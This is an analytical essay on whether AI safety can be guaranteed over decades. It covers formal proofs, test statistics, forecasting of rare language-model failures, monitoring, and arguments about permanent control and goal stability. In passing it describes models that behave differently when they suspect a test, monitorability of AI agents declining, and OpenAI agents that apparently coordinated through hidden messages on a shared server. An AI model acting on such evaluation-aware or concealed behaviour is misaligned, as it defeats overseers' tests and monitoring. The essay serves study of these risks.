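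Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and valuable, since the hospital's head of nursing might have read the assumption about idle accounts and objected to it. But it is a reason to prefer this method to others, and it doesn't show that the method will produce a guarantee strong enough for the board.

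The programme also includes monitoring software, which checks for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs and hands control to a simpler backup if it finds any. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of monitoring but thought it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but a conditional guarantee needs monitoring to check whether its conditions still hold. The harder problem is that monitoring detects only departures from the model that show up in the data, and the idle accounts in the epidemic ward looked just as the model predicted.

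Designers can also verify the system for a limited period, and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again when that period ends. Shorter periods make the proof easier and give people regular opportunities to correct the model. Risk still accumulates, since a yearly limit of one in a thousand allows a total risk of about 3% over thirty years.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Within a year of the paper, even a supporter acknowledged that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, though Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding projects. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work of writing formal proofs, and AI has since become very good at it. This helps with the verifier but much less with the world model, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a description of a hospital but not that the description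 is true.

### Safe at each moment or safe throughout

A theorem that covers an infinite period may still limit something other than cumulative risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes software that monitors a deployed AI system and gives risk ratings between 0 and 1 to its data, its hardware and its model. Each rating has a budget. When a rating is too high, the software can restrict the system, for example by switching to a safer model or requiring human approval.

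They measure violations with a number V, which is the sum of the squares of the amounts by which the ratings exceed their budgets. If no rating is over budget, V is 0. Their theorem for unlimited operation assumes that, whatever has happened up to time t,

E(Vₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − α)Vₜ + ε,

where E is the expected value given that history, α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and ε is a constant. In other words, the software tends to remove a fixed share of any violation at each step, while new disturbances add at most ε on average. The theorem concludes that, in the long run,

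P(V ≥ η) ≤ ε/(αη)

at each moment, for any threshold η above 0.

This follows from applying the assumption repeatedly. The effect of the starting value shrinks toward zero, and the disturbances add up to at most ε(1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …) = ε/α, so the average of V ends up no higher than ε/α. Because V is never negative, the probability that it reaches η is then at most ε/(αη).

The bound applies to each moment separately. Suppose each day has a 1% chance of being bad, regardless of the past. On a bad day, one rating exceeds its budget by 0.2, and on all other days every rating is within budget. V is then 0.04 on a bad day and 0 otherwise, with an average of 0.0004. The assumption holds with α = 1 and ε = 0.0004, and the theorem limits the chance that any given day is bad to 1%. But the chance of at least one bad day within a year is about 97%, and over unlimited time it is 100%.

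A different system could have the same 1% chance on each day and a much lower cumulative risk. If one agent in a hundred were over budget every day and the other ninety-nine never were, an agent chosen at random would have only a 1% chance of ever going over budget. The board can therefore learn almost nothing about the thirty-year chance from a limit on the daily chance. Banerjee and Raju also prove that violations shrink towards zero if the disturbances become small quickly enough, but they point out that the violations may still never stop.

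Their infinite-time theorem also concerns the software's own ratings. If the software rates closing idle accounts as risk-free, V can stay at 0 while the nurses are locked out. Banerjee and Raju say that the theorem's assumption is strong and that someone has to establish it for each system.

Another of their theorems comes closer to what the board needs. It limits the chance that the true risk from any of the three sources exceeds its budget at any point over a fixed number of time steps. It does this by dividing the total permitted chance among all the sources and steps. For a 5% limit over thirty years, checked daily, each source would be allowed about a one-in-660,000 chance of exceeding its budget on any given day. The software's estimates would have to be accurate on that scale, although an event that rare would happen at a single hospital only about once in 1,800 years.

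## What testing can show about long-run safety

A developer who can't prove that an agent is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. Step 4 then becomes a question of how much test evidence the hospital's board needs to justify a limit on the risk over thirty years. The best possible test result is no failures, and a simple formula gives the strength of that evidence.

### The rule of three

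Suppose an agent goes through n independent trials, and each has the same chance p of ending in a serious failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely, so the upper limit is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure is about 1%. This means that if p were any higher, 300 trials would have produced a failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that p is below 1%.

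The example guarantee at the start was that the hospital's agent has a chance below one in a thousand of causing a death within thirty years. If each trial is a thirty-year run, the engineers need about 3,000 runs without a death, or 90,000 years of operation. They could split these years among many hospitals if the hazard is constant and the same everywhere. The board's looser limit of 5% requires 59 runs without a death, or 1,770 years.

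Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Such a strict requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and that an aircraft has many critical systems. The hospital's one-in-a-thousand guarantee is nearly as strict, at about four failures per billion hours.

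### Whether fixing bugs gets there sooner

Developers repair a program when it fails, and each repair should make the next failure rarer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether these repairs could shorten the testing. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

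They then took data from six experimental programs and fitted a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the failures and repairs so far. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If repairs kept helping at that rate, the program would meet the target after 23 of them, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear (this matches the earlier figure by coincidence). Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

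Testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults hardly improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a worse one. In some large systems, reliability stops improving because a repair is as likely to do harm as good.

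Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only about sixteen months of testing. The hospital's agent performs an operation about every thirty seconds, so a simulator running many copies might get through centuries of its work in a reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had moved to whether the simulator, and whatever decides if each result is correct, can be trusted. For example, a simulated hospital would include an epidemic ward only if its builders had thought to add one.

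Littlewood and Strigini accept that ultra-reliable software exists, but say that its makers could not know they had succeeded until it had been used a great deal. This is evidence for a version of the no-bound claim that is limited to what people can show before release. It has no bearing on the certain-harm claim.

### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines such prior beliefs with the test results to give a probability for the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what this gives when the engineers start with almost no idea of the failure rate. After a period T without failure, the chance of a further period t without failure is

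T / (T + t).

If t equals T, this is one half. Thirty clean years therefore give only even odds of another thirty, and the board would need 570 clean years to be 95% sure of the next thirty. (This is less than 1,770 years because the formula averages over possible failure rates, whereas the rule of three has to exclude the bad ones.)

Stronger prior beliefs improve the odds, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs rather than from the test. In one simple version of the calculation, T becomes T + b, where b is the number of failure-free hours that the engineers' prior beliefs are worth. To have even odds of a million hours without failure after a test of 1,000 hours, they must start with a b of 999,000. Such confidence needs a scientific basis, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that software engineers rarely had one.

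By 2011 they were more interested in another kind of prior belief, the probability that a system has no relevant faults. They argue that careful design and proofs are evidence of this "perfection" rather than of any particular failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian* methods start from a modest probability of perfection and assume the worst about everything else.

Suppose the board has good reason to be 90% sure that the agent has no flaw that could cause a death, but knows nothing about how such a flaw would behave. After thirty years without a death, the worst case for the next thirty is a flaw with about an even chance of causing a death in any thirty-year period. A more dangerous flaw would probably have caused a death already, and a milder one would probably not cause one in the next thirty years either. In the worst case, the chance that the agent had the flaw and caused no death in the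 first thirty years was 10% × 50%, or 5%, and the chance that it had no flaw was 90%. Half of that 5% is 2.5%, so the chance of a death in the next thirty years is about 2.5/95, or 2.6%. However long the agent runs, the chance of a death never exceeds 10%.

That is within the board's 5% limit, and thirty similar hospitals could collect the evidence in one year. This is far less than 1,770 years, but it depends entirely on the 90% figure. That figure might be reasonable for a small program that blocks permanent deletions, but it would be hard to justify for a general-purpose agent that meets new situations every week. Even for conventional software, there is less evidence than there should be. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

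### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Driverless cars raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Even on aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before people started using them.

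Waymo has since logged 271.3 million driverless miles, which reaches the lower end of that range. But it drove most of them while already running a taxi service, so the evidence came after the decision that Kalra and Paddock wanted it to inform. The software also kept changing over those miles.

Testers can learn faster by counting something more common than deaths, such as crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) read off RAND's graph that a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could drive that far in a year. He argued that the crash rate might be the more important measure, because seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them.

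This is sensible as long as the link between minor failures and serious ones holds. The hospital could count every time the agent locks someone out of an account, and estimate from past cases how often that delays treatment. The estimate would be badly wrong if the agent's rare lockouts happened mostly in wards filled by an epidemic. Some disasters may also have no common minor version to count.

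### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers have an unusual chance to count near misses in language models, because they can ask the same question repeatedly and measure how close the model comes to giving a bad answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000 will pass most tests, but the one failure matters when millions of people use the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet occurred. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Some queries have much higher probabilities than others, and most of the risk often comes from the worst few. The researchers measured these probabilities for a small set of queries and studied how the highest ones grew as the set got larger.

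A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a bad answer. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000, so that p is about 1 in 9 million and then 1 in 3,000. If −ln p keeps halving, it will be 4 for the worst query in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000, so p will be about 2% and then 14%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no bad answers, but the trend in p would be a clear warning to expect them when the model handles many more queries.

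The forecast came from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores, where the score is −ln(−ln p), and extending it. It can be used to calculate the chance of at least one bad answer among n queries, in the same way as an agent's cumulative risk over n years. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one.

They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than the worst ones. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method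 also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though these answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

The method can extrapolate to up to about a thousand times as many queries as the testers measured, so 30,000 test operations could support a forecast for the 30 million that the hospital's agent performs in thirty years. This is far more practical than 90,000 years of testing. However, the forecast assumes that the worst cases keep following the same line, and a tenfold error would still be serious for a board whose limit is 5%.

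The larger difficulty is that testers must know which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues could recognise a dangerous recipe when a model produced one. But a tester at the hospital who measured the agent's chance of closing an idle account would have wanted it to be close to 100%.

### When a clean record stops counting

All these methods assume that the trials resemble future use. Jones and colleagues say they studied only a change in the number of queries, not in the kind of query.

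If conditions change, the rule of three needs an extra term. Let s be the share of future operations that involve situations the tests did not represent. The tests limit the chance of failure in familiar situations to about 3/n, but in new ones it could be anything up to 1. The upper limit for all operations together is therefore about

3/n + s.

Three million tests without a failure bring the first term down to one in a million. If one operation in 10,000 involves something new, as in the earlier comparison of two agents, the limit is still about 101 in a million. Further testing on the old situations can't bring it below 100 in a million. To lower it further, the designers would have to show separately that new situations are rarer than this or mostly harmless.

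Changing a system can also undermine the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do, so engineers can regain their confidence only by running the repaired version for a long time. Suppose the hospital's agent gets a new model every two years, and each version needs its own 1,770 years of operation without a death. The developer would have to run each version in 885 hospitals for the full two years, and would finish collecting the evidence just as the next version replaced it.

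The developer could instead cite its record with earlier models. If all n earlier models were safe, and the developer started with no idea of its success rate, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is therefore 1/12, or about 8%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new model is the same kind of system as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

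Unlike flight-control software, an AI model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two researchers at OpenAI, write in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often say they recognise a test, speculate about its purpose, and occasionally behave differently as a result. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a clean test record can show only that it is unlikely to misbehave in tests.

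However, suspicion does not necessarily change behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

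Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them what the test was measuring changed performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. So a model's guess about what the testers want seems to matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested.

These models behaved better in real use than in tests, which is mildly reassuring, but tests can't be relied on to overestimate the risk. A later model that correctly infers a test's purpose could look better in tests than it is. The hospital needs to know the size and direction of the gap between tests and real use for its own agent, which it can measure only by comparing the two.

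### Allowing for a limited shift

If engineers know how much conditions can change, they can keep a statistical guarantee by adding a safety margin. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this for vehicles that plan their path around others. They build on conformal prediction, the method described earlier that sets a margin from past prediction errors.

The engineers' guarantee needs a number r, an upper limit on the distance between the old distribution of errors and the new one. The meaning of r depends on how they measure distance. With one common measure, r is the most any error can grow. If a margin of 1.2 metres was wide enough 90% of the time in the old traffic, and no error can grow by more than 0.3 metres, then 1.5 metres is wide enough 90% of the time in the new traffic.

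Another measure allows a small share of cases to become arbitrarily bad. If that share is at most 5%, the engineers can still promise that their margin will be wide enough 90% of the time by choosing one that was wide enough 95% of the time in the old traffic. But this works only if the share of unpredictable cases is smaller than the permitted failure rate. A hospital that permits one failure in a thousand can't make up for a 5% share of completely new cases by widening a margin. The term s in the extended rule of three leads to the same conclusion.

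A large r makes the vehicle so cautious that it may find no acceptable path. Rahaman and colleagues reduce r by having the vehicle observe an indicator of current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on data from several sets of conditions then produces artificial errors that match the current ones. The robust margin therefore has to cover only the difference between the artificial errors and the real errors.

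One test used a simulated two-lane corridor with ten traffic patterns, five of which the model had not trained on. The safety target was 90%. When the vehicle fixed its path at the start, a margin based on one old pattern led to frequent collisions, and artificial data without an extra margin led to some. With the extra margin, safety was nearly perfect in all ten patterns. However, four of the five unseen patterns lay between patterns the model had trained on, so they were fairly mild departures from its training.

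The guarantee covers a whole drive, which is better than a limit on each moment. It assumes that the vehicle can always find an acceptable path and, above all, that r is correct. Rahaman and colleagues write that without prior knowledge "it is not possible to know the distribution shift r". They estimate it from a few examples of the new conditions or, if there are none, from the nearest conditions they have seen. Neither method would have let the hospital's designers predict how different an epidemic ward would be. Rahaman and colleagues also leave the case where other drivers respond to the vehicle for later work, so their guarantee does not yet cover shifts that the vehicle itself causes.

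### What monitoring adds after release

Once a system is in use, each day of operation tests the current version under real conditions, which makes up for several weaknesses of testing before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts for monitoring too. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability seen so far, update the forecast as new queries arrive, and estimate how much longer the system can run at low risk. The forecast would then depend less on whether the original test queries were typical.

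Monitoring can also prevent harm directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the text of its reasoning. A monitor that detects a mistake or an unauthorised action can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. These techniques may also be getting less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model misbehaving, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

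A cautious developer might combine monitoring with a slow release, starting with one hospital and adding others as the record of safe operation grows. This limits how many patients a failure can reach and lets engineers repair the agent before more hospitals use it, but it does little to prevent the first failure. Under Littlewood and Strigini's near-ignorance formula, an agent that has run for one hospital-year without a failure has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a total of ten without one. Adding the other nine years all at once or a month at a time makes no difference, because the chances for the separate stages multiply to the same figure. A slow release improves those odds only if the engineers learn something during it that lets them remove the danger.

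Developers can usually learn from failures when the failures are small. Waymo's engineers discovered the problem with closed freeway lanes when cars drove into them without hurting anyone, and they could try again when the first repairs didn't work. An irreversible failure allows no second attempt. Until one happens, the record shows no such failures, and the rule of three gives only a weak upper limit on how likely one is.

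Monitoring helps against such a failure only if there are warning signs, someone recognises them, and there is enough time to act. The hospital could meet these conditions by having every refused login at a medicine cabinet sound an alarm at a desk where someone can open the cabinet within a minute. OpenAI had plenty of warning signs in July, but staff took eleven days to discover what was happening.

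## Whether control must eventually fail or goals can be kept stable

The hospital's board might accept that proofs, tests and monitoring can't yet give it a thirty-year guarantee, but still hope that better methods will. Roman Yampolskiy thinks no method could keep a superintelligent system safe permanently. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue almost the opposite, that AI could make it possible to hold an institution to its goals for millions of years.

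### The perpetual safety machine

In June 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. Koçak and colleagues used their language models to break the argument into premises, including one that Yampolskiy left unstated (the sixth):

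1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Permanent control of a superintelligence is like a perpetual safety machine.
3. AI systems will keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, while dealing with the outside world and with malicious people.
4. An existential failure allows no second chance.
5. Guaranteeing permanent safety means writing the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.
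6. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
7. Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for systems that modify themselves.
8. A self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, so no guarantee about its properties will last.

The comparison with physics adds very little. A perpetual motion machine would have to keep doing work without energy from outside, which the conservation of energy rules out. Nobody has identified a similar quantity that safety uses up and designers can't replace. An AI system with staff who check and repair it is more like a clock that somebody winds every week, which breaks no law of physics. Koçak and colleagues classify the second premise as a definition, which seems right. It illustrates the conclusion for people who already accept it, but support for the conclusion has to come from the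 other premises.

The premise about bugs is the weakest. Software can contain thousands of bugs without killing anyone, and a guarantee only has to limit the risk of serious harm. The premise about formal verification has the same fault, because under it, anything short of certainty counts as failure. Fridman objected in the interview that there is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI destroying civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that a system able to affect all of humanity can do damage in proportion. His reply explains why a failure could be worse, but not why any given bug would cause the worst kind of failure.

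The last premise is better. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on a shared server, so an engineer who checked only the models' weights would have missed much of what influenced the agents. This is a good reason to restrict where a system can write, or to check every command it issues, regardless of what it has stored elsewhere.

Yampolskiy also said that people can keep up with AI for a while but "cannot do it indefinitely", because eventually the gap in intelligence will be too large and an attacker needs only one weakness. This may well be true of people trying to control a hostile superintelligence, but it leaves open whether one that began with good goals could keep them.

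Remmelt Ellen takes up that possibility in *Designing for perpetual control*. A motion machine stops when its energy runs out, he writes, whereas a machine that keeps learning would go on running but no longer as its makers intended. He grants that no machine will run for ever, and calls his learning machine an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine that the physicist Sadi Carnot imagined. Engineers can use Carnot's engine to calculate the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, which is 40% for one working between 500 and 300 kelvin. Ellen has no comparable formula for how quickly control must decay. He attributes the decay to "complex evolutionary dynamics", so his version of the comparison depends on substrate-needs convergence.

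### How the parts of an AI could evolve

Substrate-needs convergence is the main argument for the certain-harm claim. It concerns AI that no longer needs people, because machines run the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply its spare parts. Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry treat such an AI as a changing population of components, including hardware, programs and the connections between them. Components whose side effects lead to more components of the same kind become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

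Two versions of a program could manage the cooling in the AI's data centres. If one reports slightly more wear, factories will build more of the equipment it runs on, and its numbers might grow 1% faster per generation than the other's. If it starts as one copy in a million, it would then make up half of all copies after about 1,390 generations, or about 350 years at one generation every three months.

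Machines endanger people because they need different conditions. Melting silicon for chips takes more than 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best in the cold and don't need oxygen. Human bodies need to stay close to room temperature all their lives. The theory predicts that the components' side effects will gradually change the Earth to suit machines, killing living things, even if no part of the AI has this as a goal.

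In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), Will Petillo sets out the theory in nine steps. He doesn't say whether he believes it, and tries only to show that it is plausible.

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself has effects that even it can't foresee.
3. As a result, some of its parts will act in more growth-oriented ways than it intended.
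4. Selection favours those parts.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So a superintelligence will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever its makers designed it to value.

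The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the next two are at least plausible. The theory depends almost entirely on the fifth, as its defenders and critics agree. If the fifth is false, some parts of the AI may drift, but the rest can find and fix them.

### Whether control can keep up

Ellen describes control as a loop of five steps. A system has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with what it is supposed to achieve, and correct the difference. The hospital's agent does this when it reads the login records, works out who uses each account, predicts what closing one would do, checks the prediction against its rules, and closes the account or leaves it open.

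Each step of control misses something. Sensors are noisy and can't be everywhere. A model can't include code that the AI will learn from data it hasn't yet seen. Small errors in a simulation can grow quickly. There is no common scale for comparing effects such as cheaper power and dirtier rivers. Corrections arrive late and reach only some places.

Ellen points out that the gaps compound. If each step handled 99% of problems, the whole loop would handle about 95%. This shows that control is incomplete, which few people deny, but the fifth premise requires it to be *insufficient*. The loop also runs repeatedly. If each round independently misses 5% of the remaining problems, only 1 in 8,000 gets past three rounds, but a problem that no sensor can register gets past every round.

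Petillo says that proving the fifth premise is "beyond the scope" of his post, and offers an intuition instead. People can predict the pressure of a gas because the movements of its molecules average out, but they can't predict for long the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, because tiny errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, he suggests, even a superintelligence won't be able to control the consequences of its actions.

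People can control things whose long-run behaviour they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, so a small error would grow until the telescope drifted away. Engineers keep it on course by firing its thrusters every few weeks. They measure the error often and correct it while it is small, so they don't need an accurate forecast for the next twenty years. But they do need to know where the telescope should be, and they need propellant, which will eventually run out.

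Selection makes the problem harder than keeping a telescope on course. If checks removed 2% of the faster-growing cooling program's copies in each generation, the program would die out instead of taking over. But checks remove only the variants they can detect. Ellen argues that this leaves the undetectable ones to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. This is the theory's best point because it gives a reason safeguards might get worse with use. It doesn't show that the hidden variants will be deadly, or that designers can't improve the checks just as quickly.

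Petillo compares harmful variants to cancer. The body suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some survive and kill the person. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better than the immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its scale. Elephants have many times more cells than people and yet seem to die of cancer less often, so having more parts doesn't necessarily reduce control.

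Ellen would presumably answer that evolution improved the elephant's defences because they helped elephants survive. Safeguards that protect people would use up the machines' resources without helping the machines survive, so selection would tend to remove those safeguards. This is a serious reply, but it works only if the safeguards can change. Whether designers could prevent such changes depends on error correction.

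### Objections to the theory

One critic pointed out that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, so small errors need not accumulate. Petillo accepted that if this is right, the fifth premise fails and so does the conclusion. But he doubted that the record of human engineering carries over to a superintelligence, which would shape world events, a much larger job than keeping an aircraft flying. People also depend on the natural world, so they have a reason to stop when they damage it, whereas an AI could make the air unbreathable without harming itself.

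A comment on Ellen's essay observed that humanity is also a population that never stops learning, so the same logic should apply to people. Petillo's second point answers this comment too, and it convincingly explains why an *indifferent* AI wouldn't protect living things. But Petillo's argument is supposed to cover an AI that starts out caring about them, and such an AI would have a reason to stop too.

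Another commenter told a story about a villager who loves his neighbours and learns that he will turn into a werewolf at the next full moon and kill them all. He would kill himself first, and a more capable man would also make sure that no werewolf could ever bite anyone again. If people can work out that a well-meaning superintelligence is bound to become deadly, the superintelligence can work it out too and shut itself down in time.

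A defender of the theory replied that the story assumes an alignment that can't last, and that an AI with any other goal would choose to survive. But the commenter had assumed only that the AI starts out aligned, as Petillo's post does. To answer the objection, the theory's supporters would have to show that the AI's goals drift before it understands the danger, or that by the time it does, it can't shut down everything it has started. Either claim could be true, but the nine steps don't include them.

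Critics also want to see the proof. When someone asked for a link to a proof of the fifth premise, a defender replied that the reasoning uses unfamiliar language and that few people had been willing to spend long enough on it. In *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Remmelt Ellen announced a project in November 2024 to turn one model of the argument into mathematics, so that others could easily verify it. The project aimed to show that the effects selection can act on outgrow those that any control system can correct. According to the project's description, explaining the model to Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work on the long-term future, had taken eight hours of conversation. The reading list for the June 2025 *Limits to Control Workshop* still listed the paper by Sandberg and two co-authors as forthcoming.

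The fifth premise makes a claim about "any system of any type", so a single counterexample would refute it. An argument can be correct before anyone has formalised it, but critics have no good reason to accept this premise until they can check the reasoning. Even if the project proved what it set out to show, the effects that nobody can correct might be mostly harmless, so someone would still have to show that selection favours the deadly ones.

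The timescale is equally unclear. One commenter could believe a proof that covered infinite time, but asked whether the disaster would arrive before the end of the universe. Petillo answered that the argument doesn't rely on infinite time or on periods too long to matter. Ellen writes of "hundreds of years". Neither derives a timescale, and any estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If the cooling program's advantage were 0.01% per generation instead of 1%, it would need about 35,000 years to take over half the data centres, and its rivals' designers would have plenty of time to notice.

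### Keeping information intact for a million years

Finnveden and his co-authors start with the narrower problem of storing a goal without losing any of it. They propose using *digital error correction*, a set of methods for finding and repairing mistakes in data.

Suppose a computer stores one bit, a 0 or a 1, and each year the bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping by accident. After a thousand years, it has about a 43% chance of being wrong. Now suppose three computers in different cities store the same bit. Once a year they compare their copies and change any copy that disagrees with the other two. The majority becomes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million each year, or about 0.3% over a thousand years.

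The repairs are essential. If nobody compared the three copies until the end of the thousand years, the majority would be wrong about 40% of the time, which is hardly better than a single copy.

More copies make errors much less likely. If nineteen copies of a quadrillion bits were compared every year for a million years, there would be only about a 1 in 11,000 chance that most copies of even one bit were ever wrong. In practice, engineers use more efficient codes than plain copying. They can also protect calculations by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The computing needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so it roughly doubles when a calculation goes from a million operations to a trillion.

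These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that lands on a computer destroys all its bits at once. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space.

Finnveden and colleagues also use error correction to answer the worry about evolution. Viruses evolve because cells make occasional mistakes when copying genes, and digital systems could reduce such mistakes to practically zero. A safeguard stored with error correction would not gradually mutate. This does not refute Petillo's third premise, because he counts more than copying errors as variation. An AI also changes when it learns new code from its inputs or when someone connects its parts in a new way. Finnveden and colleagues agree that different experiences would make systems differ, but they expect the differences to be small and think supervision and frequent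 resets could keep them small.

### Keeping a goal while learning about the world

Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program accurately. If the program learns something that changes its goals, error correction will preserve the change. Designers might prevent this if they could store an AI's goals separately from everything else it knows, but people's values seem to be tangled up with their habits, intuitions and beliefs, and an AI's may be too. Goals also depend on concepts. An AI that has to protect democracy, for example, may come to understand the word differently after a century of political change.

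*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several measures for novel situations. An institution could store its original AI system and, whenever a difficult case arose, start a copy with no experience beyond that point. The copy would learn only what it needed to judge the case. Better still, the institution could start many copies, tell each one the facts in a different order, and let them discuss their conclusions. If the verdict depended on the order, something other than the original values would be influencing it.

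An institution could periodically return systems that do routine work to a well-tested state. For jobs that need years of accumulated knowledge, it would have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and keep retesting them. It could also have several systems with slightly different backgrounds decide separately and follow the majority, which removes drift in random directions.

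A cautious institution could go further and keep its systems away from any argument or information that seemed to change their values. If it had to make a decision it couldn't safely think through, it would settle for a second-best option that was certain not to be catastrophic. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, and then in technology and society, so that it never had to apply its original values to anything new.

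The measures are well suited to an AI whose goals have drifted, but they would not have helped the epidemic ward. A fresh copy of the hospital's agent would also have closed the accounts, because the original followed the same ninety-day rule, and a hundred copies would have voted unanimously to do so. Resets preserve the designers' mistakes along with what they got right. Similarly, rebuilding the server at OpenAI erased the agents' messages but apparently not the habit of cooperating that had produced them.

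Voting also improves reliability only when each system's error rate is low enough. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Sandberg says that below a certain error threshold, people can combine unreliable processes into a much more reliable one, and that something like this might happen with AI. For example, if three systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. The systems' error rates may be well below the threshold in familiar situations but above it in unforeseen ones.

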